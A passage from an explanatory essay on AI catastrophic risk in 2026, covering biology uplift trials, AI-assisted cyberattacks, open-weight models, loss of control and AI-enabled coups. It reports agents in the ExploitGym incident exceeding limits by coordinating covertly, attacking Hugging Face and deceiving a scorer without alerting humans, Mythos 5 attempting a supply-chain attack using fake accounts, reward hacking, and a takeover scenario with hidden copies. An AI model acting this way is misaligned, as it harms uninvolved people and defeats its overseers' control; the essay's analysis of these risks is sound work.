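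The models may still have helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the AI group rated the models as less useful as the weeks went by.

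In the five-step example, multiplying the chance of success at each step by 1.4 would make the whole attack about five times as likely to succeed. The trial showed little sign of gains compounding like this. Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of only about 1.3 times for the whole core sequence. One possible reason is that the steps were not independent. If the same careful people tend to succeed at every task, with or without AI, help with each task adds less than multiplication suggests.

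The trial's greatest weakness is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one process, so even the people who finished had not shown that they could do all of that alone.

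A later analysis also casts doubt on the most reassuring explanation of the result, which is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to choose the right materials, but only 29 of them had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% it had seemed to be. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

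Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that took part in the reanalysis. The evidence shows fairly well that the language models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weak evidence of what people could do with the models of late 2026, especially with more time and better training in using them.

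AI agents have also begun to run experiments. At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the machines that carry them out. But according to *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals, and the researchers did not test whether a beginner could use the system for anything dangerous. An agent like this can replace some of its user's expertise, but only if someone else has already supplied a working laboratory.

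### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI agents can carry out much more of a cyberattack by themselves than of a biological attack, because the target is already connected to the internet. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop). Attackers had combined software designed to test an organisation's defences with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. Some victims had outages, and in other cases attackers took control of systems.

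The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. They exploited known weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Similarly, the agent in the five-step example succeeds because it can easily try again, not because it has more knowledge. The attacks also generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

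Attackers now need to give AI agents very little instruction. In one case that Johnson describes, an attacker asked an agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without telling it what to look for. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The attacker still chose the target and started the attack, unlike in cases where agents attack without instruction.

The NCSC's evidence comes from incidents that organisations report, so part of the rise could be due to victims getting better at recognising AI tools. Earlier experimental evidence was also less alarming. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants had AI tools for a series of cybersecurity challenges. It reports "limited evidence of uplift". Real attackers do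 not necessarily have better models than the participants did. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says that many use older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. But Johnson reports that software which guides a model through an attack can make even these models powerful for skilled users.

The most capable models may soon find new weaknesses as well as exploit old ones. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models have solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaws. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges organisations to reassess their risks as a result.

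### Open-weight models and the time defenders have

When a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can monitor how people use the model, block dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. None of this works with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can see, and the developer can never take back all the copies.

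The best open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability. The best closed models had scored 157 in March, 165 in April and 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

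Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was about the same in December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two models performed about equally on three new tests, and Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. The lag in overall ability may be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

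The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in July. Defenders with access to the closed model have six months to find such flaws in their own software, write fixes and get users to install them. If finding and fixing the flaws takes four months and a hospital needs another three to install the update, the hospital will be exposed for a month to anyone who downloads the open model.

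Defenders may have less time than the six months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. Illegal resellers can give attackers access to closed models before then, and many defenders don't get a closed model on the day it's released. Faster AI research would also give defenders more to do in the same six months.

Open-weight models also make retries cheaper. On one of AISI's simulated networks, a long attack attempt cost about $85 with a Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek got less far in each. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected organisation.

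The lag is similar in biology, but defenders have fewer ways to use the time. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, was only a few months behind the leading models in both biology and hacking, and it refused none of the dangerous tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Six months may be enough to repair a browser, since software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but it may be far too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

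### What AGI would add

An attacker who lacks a skill usually has to recruit someone who has it, and any recruit might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police. If a plot needed ten specialists and each had a 20% chance of exposing it, it would have an 11% chance of staying secret (0.8¹⁰). If AI could replace nine of the specialists, that chance would rise to 80%. AGI in the sense of "humans in the cloud" could do virtually any specialist's thinking, so a single person could have the expertise of a large team without trusting anyone.

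The AI might also refuse to help with an attack, and the company running it might report the user. These protections would be strong if AGI stayed on a few companies' computers and those companies monitored it well. They would be much weaker if an open-weight model reached the same level some months later, because users could train it not to refuse. The number of people who might attempt a complex attack would then depend less on how many had the skills and more on how many had the computing power and the desire to do harm.

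An agent that could complete every step of a cyberattack would remove the need for skilled accomplices even if it could do nothing else, so this change does not require AGI. Current agents have already completed every step against weakly defended targets, as in the Argentine case. AGI would make this possible against harder targets, where an attacker might have to work for months, adapt to surprises and persuade employees to help. The two abilities that matter most here are doing every task in the attack and working autonomously for long periods.

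In biology, AGI would make a larger difference to planning and judgement, where the trial's participants often received bad advice. "Humans in the cloud" could coach somebody through an experiment or send instructions to an automated laboratory, but a person or machine would still have to do the physical work. How much AGI would add therefore depends partly on robots and on who can get into laboratories, neither of which is part of the definition.

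### What superintelligence might add

A superintelligent system might think of attacks that nobody has conceived. It might find new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, which today's best models can already do to some extent, or it might invent a new kind of attack. Existing precautions would be useless against a new kind of attack because nobody would have known to prepare for it, and the NCSC's reassurance that good practice prevents nearly all current attacks would no longer apply.

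There is no direct evidence of the second ability. A system could have it in software alone, much as chess programs surpass people only at chess. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to assume that AI can only recombine what experts already know. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a new biological agent might behave differently in a living body from how its designer predicted. Even a very intelligent designer would probably need experiments, which take time and equipment and might attract attention. A purely digital attack would have fewer of these limits, so superintelligence could make unforeseen attacks possible sooner in computing than in biology.

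### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Lambert (2026) describes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* a similar rush to repair software after a wave of serious flaws came to light in what some people called "Black October".

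Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own source code, test it before release and write a single fix for all users. If old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, AI could eventually help remove most of them. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the brush that makes such fires dangerous. The comparison holds only if programmers, and the AI systems that now write much of their code, add new flaws more slowly than they remove them.

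Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models prevented those models from helping. A rule that kept strong open-weight models off the market would have removed that option, but attackers might still have been able to use closed models through stolen or illegally resold access.

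In the short term, though, attackers may gain more. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects this because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from errors. If an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker can usually try again, but a defender's agent could harm patients by wrongly shutting down a hospital's network. Hasty repairs can also cause outages.

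A published fix can help attackers until users install it, because it shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. Defenders would gain more from AI if they could also shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it, which often depends on an organisation's staff, budget and tolerance for interruptions.

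Defenders' main advantage against biological attacks is that attackers need physical materials and equipment. However good an attacker's AI is, suppliers can check who is ordering dangerous genetic material, and laboratories can control who uses their equipment. AI can also help detect outbreaks and design vaccines. But vaccines still need trials and factories, so responding after an attack would probably be slow even with superintelligent help.

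## Loss of human control over AI

The hacking and biological attacks discussed so far each involve a person who wants to do harm. AI could also do harm that nobody wants, if it works towards something its developers or users didn't intend. Researchers call this misalignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that misalignment includes failing to respect the limits that people have set.

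A simple game-playing program and, in theory, a superintelligence can both pursue the wrong goal. The damage depends on what else the system can do while pursuing it.

### A racing boat that went in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the result. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the program learned only from points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the route. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

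The score was a misspecified goal, meaning one that differs from what people want. The difference didn't matter for most players, because they usually got points by racing. Suppose that finishing the race earns 1,000 points in two minutes, and that a clumsy program could earn 800 points in the same time by circling. That program would finish the race, and its developers would think they had chosen a good score. A more skilful program that could earn 1,200 points by circling would never finish. Greater ability can therefore expose a fault in a goal that seemed to work for a less capable program.

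The harm in this case was trivial because the program could only steer a boat inside a game, and the developers could stop it or change the score whenever they liked. An agent built on a language model has many more options. If someone asks it to make software pass a set of tests, it can fix the software, but it may also be able to rewrite the tests. With internet access, it may find ways to raise its score that affect people who have nothing to do with the task.

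### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

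Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI was not using any such check. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this nonexistent scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked.

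METR used AI to label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
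| Helping other agents | 21 |

Like the boat, the agents were pursuing a score, but they could tell that they were doing something people had not asked for. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task, and one of these explained why it went ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would have meant manipulating a real person. METR found that between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

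The incident shows that these agents put passing the test above limits they understood, and that they would give up their own chance of success to help other agents pass without being told to. It does not show that they had a plan against people or an aim that would have outlasted the test. They directed nearly all their deception at the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans.

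The evidence about their goals is also limited. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They relied on OpenAI's models to read most of the records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main model was internal, and OpenAI describes it as "highly persistent". OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or run it again. They also could not examine how its training had produced this behaviour or whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, both of which would help to show what its goals were.

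### The UK test and the model that knew better

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month, in a test where agents had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately gives models internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. In a technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for its own model, Claude Mythos 5, as nine of 43 runs.

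In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software the victim relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the incident would mostly be a mistake about whether they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by rerunning the episode in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing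 to do with the test. They then let some copies of the model continue, and asked others directly whether the attack was acceptable.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with as many as 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", after which it attacked in three of 25 runs.

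Its errors also tended to support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers that the maintainer was simulated, and none for the opposite conclusion. An honest but careless reasoner would presumably make some mistakes each way, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model arrives at whatever belief lets it carry on with its plan.

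The experiment is good evidence that a model can state a limit correctly and still break it. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do real harm. This may be because alignment training affects how a model answers direct questions more than how it behaves during a long, difficult task. Testing this would require details of the training that the researchers did not have.

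The experiment does not show that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone, because the maintainer was an obstacle to getting the flag. The figure of three in 25 may also be misleading. Developers would normally put such a rule in their instructions to the model, not in a summary of its past work, and a model might follow instructions more reliably.

### How much the test conditions explain

Both incidents happened in tests with safeguards off, where agents were told to hack something. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up its tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also assumed that it did not need to tell well-trained models to leave real people alone. In LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader cites an estimate that 30–40% of the programs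 in ExploitGym were impossible to break into as intended, and argues that this was a major cause of the attack. An agent can complete an impossible task only by cheating, so it may have learned to cheat if its training rewarded success.

Some people also object to calling these agents "rogue". A commenter on an essay about the Hugging Face attack suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it.

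Some evidence suggests that such incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for them in about 481 million records of Claude's activity. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four came from tests built by a single partner, and in each Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. A configuration error had connected it anyway, so people were largely responsible for its mistaken belief.

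Four in 481 million is only partly reassuring, because most of those records probably gave Claude no opportunity to reach an outside system. Only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a second look. The search also did not cover the AISI incident, in which about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs went beyond what the testers had allowed. The rate evidently depends heavily on the situation, and it seems to be highest when tasks are hard and restrictions are loose.

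The sceptical readings are convincing as arguments that the agents had not turned against people, but less convincing as reasons not to worry. Companies want to give agents hard tasks, some of which will turn out to be impossible, and people often give software more access than they intended. People worried about misspecified goals have in mind this kind of system, which, like the boat, has no hostile feelings but tries very hard to complete its task and treats everything else as less important.

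Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity. To Cotra, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it was supposed to pass. In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would first set up a hidden group of copies on an AI company's computers, then bring newer and more capable models into it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of how the company developed later AI systems, which governments and armed forces might by then depend on. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, which is a much weaker claim than that they will take over by then.

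"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The attack showed that many agents can cooperate for days on something people did not want. But they were trying to pass a test, and most steps in Cotra's sequence require agents that pursue a common aim for months or years, across several generations of models. No agent in the incident seems to have had such a long-term aim.

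### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out what a catastrophe would require in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The systems to worry about have three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
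- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- Strategic awareness. That model is accurate enough for the system to understand what it could gain by getting and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith chose not to require AGI. An AI could have all three properties and still be unable to write a good novel or fix a pipe, as long as it is good at tasks that bring power.

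| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing program | No | Little or none | No | It can only steer a boat in a game |
| Agents of July 2026 | In part, mainly in hacking | Yes, over hours or days | In part | Their aims concerned one test, and people controlled the computers |
| "Humans in the cloud" | Yes | Yes | Yes | What people allow it to control, and its need for people |

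None of these properties makes a system dangerous if it pursues only what people want. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom observed that many different goals give an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a desire for power or survival. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and the argument that AI might seek power starts from it. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal, and an AI can't pursue any goal if someone switches it off. For example, an AI with the goal of curing malaria can do more with a million computers than with ten, and so can one with the goal of maximising a company's profits.

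The Hugging Face attack fits this well in one respect. Two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in infrastructure or credentials in general, though these were useful to them only as a means to pass a test. But several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, usually because they believed they had already lost any chance of passing. One that still had plenty of time left considered this and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." These agents valued their own continuation only as long as it served the goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. This means that a capable agent won't automatically avoid shutdown.

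An agent's reason to seek power can be weak. An agent that has an hour to book a hotel would gain almost nothing by taking over a data centre, and would risk a lot by trying. Another agent might have a reason to seek power but never act on it because it strongly prefers permitted methods. The danger is greatest when a system has ambitious, open-ended goals and gives little weight to how it achieves them. The 2026 incidents are worrying mainly because the agents gave so little weight to limits they had correctly described.

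Carlsmith also estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building them so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
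| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. The first two steps look much more likely now than when Carlsmith wrote, and if both were certain, the other four would give about 10%. The numbers are one person's judgement, and multiplying a long chain of them can mislead. The true risk is higher than the product if a catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, and much lower if one of the later steps is close to impossible.

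### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent, because there would be many human-level machines rather than one.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just trained a model therefore already has enough computers to run a huge number of copies:

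copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for each copy × seconds in a year)

If training an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds). Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

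If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, they could earn money online, buy more computing power, pay people to act for them and look for human allies, none of which would require a brilliant new invention. Karnofsky argues that a hostile population of that size, with roughly human skills, would threaten civilisation whatever methods it chose.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If each needed as much as a human brain (10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to estimates Restrepo cites), the same training computers could run only about 32,000 to 3.2 million copies for a year. A group of 32,000 experts could do great damage, especially by hacking, but humans would far outnumber them.

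The argument also assumes that the copies would act together. A company's copies normally work for different customers on unrelated jobs, so it is not obvious why they would cooperate. But in the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI had launched separately and meant to have no contact set up a division of labour within days, with some agents assigning work to dozens of others. METR thinks they achieved things that an agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone, even with much more time. The attack makes it hard to argue that copies will stay separate just because nobody tells them to cooperate.

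The agents worked together inefficiently, though. They overwrote one another's work, and one gave its peers about forty seconds to object to a plan before going ahead. In their largest mistake, hundreds of agents acted on a false belief about the scorer when they already had everything they needed to pass. Extra copies did not correct the shared error, as is the case in any team that runs on a single model. A hundred million identical copies probably can't keep a plan secret for a year if one copy can't.

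For this reason, Karnofsky's argument is much stronger for AGI than for today's agents. If a population of AIs were excellent programmers with poor judgement, people might be able to exploit that weakness, but AIs that can each do virtually everything a top human can do would have no obvious weakness to exploit.

### What superintelligence and self-sufficiency would add

A few copies of a superintelligent system, far better than people at strategy, persuasion and science, might achieve what would otherwise take millions. They would leave fewer traces and need fewer computers. As with cyberattacks, people might face methods that nobody had prepared for. If AI research speeds up, the time between the first AGI and superintelligence might be too short for people to learn from early failures.

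Intelligence by itself has limits. A superintelligence in a data centre would need time for experiments, and it would begin with no property, legal authority or body. Those who fear it expect that it could get what it needed from people by paying, deceiving or persuading them. Nobody can test this in advance, which is a major reason people disagree about it so much.

If an AI that was not self-sufficient killed or disabled most of humanity, it would soon lose its electricity, and its hardware would wear out over the following years. As long as AI depends on people in this way, even a hostile superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep a large number of them alive and working. People would also keep some bargaining power, since they could threaten to stop working.

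An AI that depended on human workers could still take over. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and an AI that controlled money, communications and weapons might keep human workers under its control for a long time. That could be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived. But causing human extinction would be a poor strategy for an AI until robots could maintain the whole supply chain from mines to data centres. Toner's milestone of self-sufficient AI therefore matters more for extinction risk than a company's announcement that it has achieved AGI.

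### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that predictions of catastrophe from misaligned AGI confuse capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power also depends on what the system has access to, what the law lets it do and who obeys it. For example, even the best military strategist cannot order an attack without an army. On their view, people decide whether an AI may move money, run machinery or command soldiers, however capable it becomes, and safety policy should concentrate on those decisions.

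The distinction explains why the same fault was harmless in the boat-racing game. It also means that people can reduce the damage from misspecified goals, without solving that problem, by limiting what an AI can do. For example, an AI that can only recommend a payment does less damage when it is wrong than one that can make the payment.

However, a capable system can sometimes acquire power that nobody chose to give it. OpenAI did not decide to let its agents communicate or enter Hugging Face's systems. They did so by finding weaknesses in the barriers around them, as a skilled human hacker might. The better AI becomes at hacking and persuasion, the less its power depends on what people have formally allowed. But the agents had no lasting control over anything, and their power was easy to take away. Many stopped running on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face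 locked out the rest the next day.

Competition may also lead people to hand over power voluntarily. Suppose an AI agent can do a job in ten minutes but then waits fifty minutes for a person to approve it. A company that drops the approval step gets six jobs an hour instead of one. If nothing goes wrong, companies that keep the step may lose their customers to rivals that drop it. An army that waits for human decisions could face the same pressure from an enemy that doesn't. Carlsmith argues, partly on the basis of such incentives, that people will build and use dangerous systems even if they know about the risk. Gradually handing decisions to AI could cause harm even if no system seeks power.

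Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI is bad for business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has outlasted competitors with worse safety records. Their argument is reasonable when failures are frequent, visible and expensive for the company responsible. A crash leads to a lawsuit and bad publicity, and regulators can withdraw the company's permit. The argument is less reassuring about rare and enormous failures. A company might profit from an unsafe system for years before anything serious happened, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Companies can also learn from the lawsuits and lost business that follow an ordinary accident, but they would have no such chance after one that nobody recovers from.

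The disagreement is therefore more about whether people will keep control of what AI can access than about whether AI will become capable. AGI would make that control harder to keep because it would be better at getting around restrictions and so useful that people would have more reason to remove them.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

A review that METR published in October 2026 provides the most direct evidence on whether limited capability is what protects people today. Anthropic had issued a Risk Report in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report considers three routes to catastrophe, including misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February.

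METR's best guess in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from the misalignment of Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but for a different reason. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

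In simplified form, the risk depends on two probabilities:

risk of catastrophe = chance that a system makes a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

An example with invented numbers shows why METR's reasoning matters. If a model has a 10% chance of making an attempt, and an attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the risk is one in 10,000. Most people would call that low for a single system, though not negligible. Suppose a later model is just as likely to make an attempt, but the attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. The risk is then one in 50, or 200 times as high.

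If the risk were low because of good alignment, a more capable model that was equally well aligned might also be safe. But if it is low because capability is limited, that protection will weaken as AI improves, which is what the companies are working towards. METR's review therefore supports the view that AGI would make a large difference to this route to harm. It also suggests that the risk could increase before AGI, because each model that plans better, works longer or hacks more effectively could have a higher chance of success.

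Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an attempt would also have to overcome obstacles outside the company, such as banks, armies and power grids that AI does not control. Those obstacles also reduce the chance of success, and people could strengthen them. The review is mostly a warning that the protections inside one leading company contributed little.

Better alignment could also make up for greater capability. In the replays of the AISI incident, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Mythos 5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, so it might behave worse when it did not suspect one. In the invented example, the chance of an attempt would have to fall from 10% to 0.05% to keep the risk at one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need about 6,000 runs without an attempt, and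 the model would have to behave the same way outside the tests.

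## Seizing and keeping political power

An AI that follows orders perfectly can still be dangerous if the person giving the orders wants to take over a country. Until now, nobody has been able to do that alone, because they needed soldiers to carry weapons, officials to collect taxes and run the courts, and workers to produce the income that is taxed. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, leak a document or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, and that this spreads power through society.

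Refusing an order can take time to work. In October 1973 US President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than comply, and a third official carried out the order. But the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office within ten months.

AI that falls short of AGI weakens this check because a ruler needs fewer people for some jobs, especially watching the population. Other jobs, such as making arrests and guarding the palace, still depend on humans who can refuse.

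### Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition is narrow AI that matches a face in a picture to a name in a database. Police can use it to identify people at a protest or to follow someone they suspect of planning one. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether Chinese police buy it in response to unrest and whether it then prevents further unrest. They combined three kinds of data:

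- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports.
- Nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one of them, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.
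- Daily records from 260 weather stations.

They first compared each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) with itself over time, allowing for national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), or about 18 incidents, local police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter.

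Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore separately examined unrest predicted by local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The estimated effect of this unrest was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

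Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it may have more unrest even if it is effective. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest did so less where police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × weather × AI + other factors

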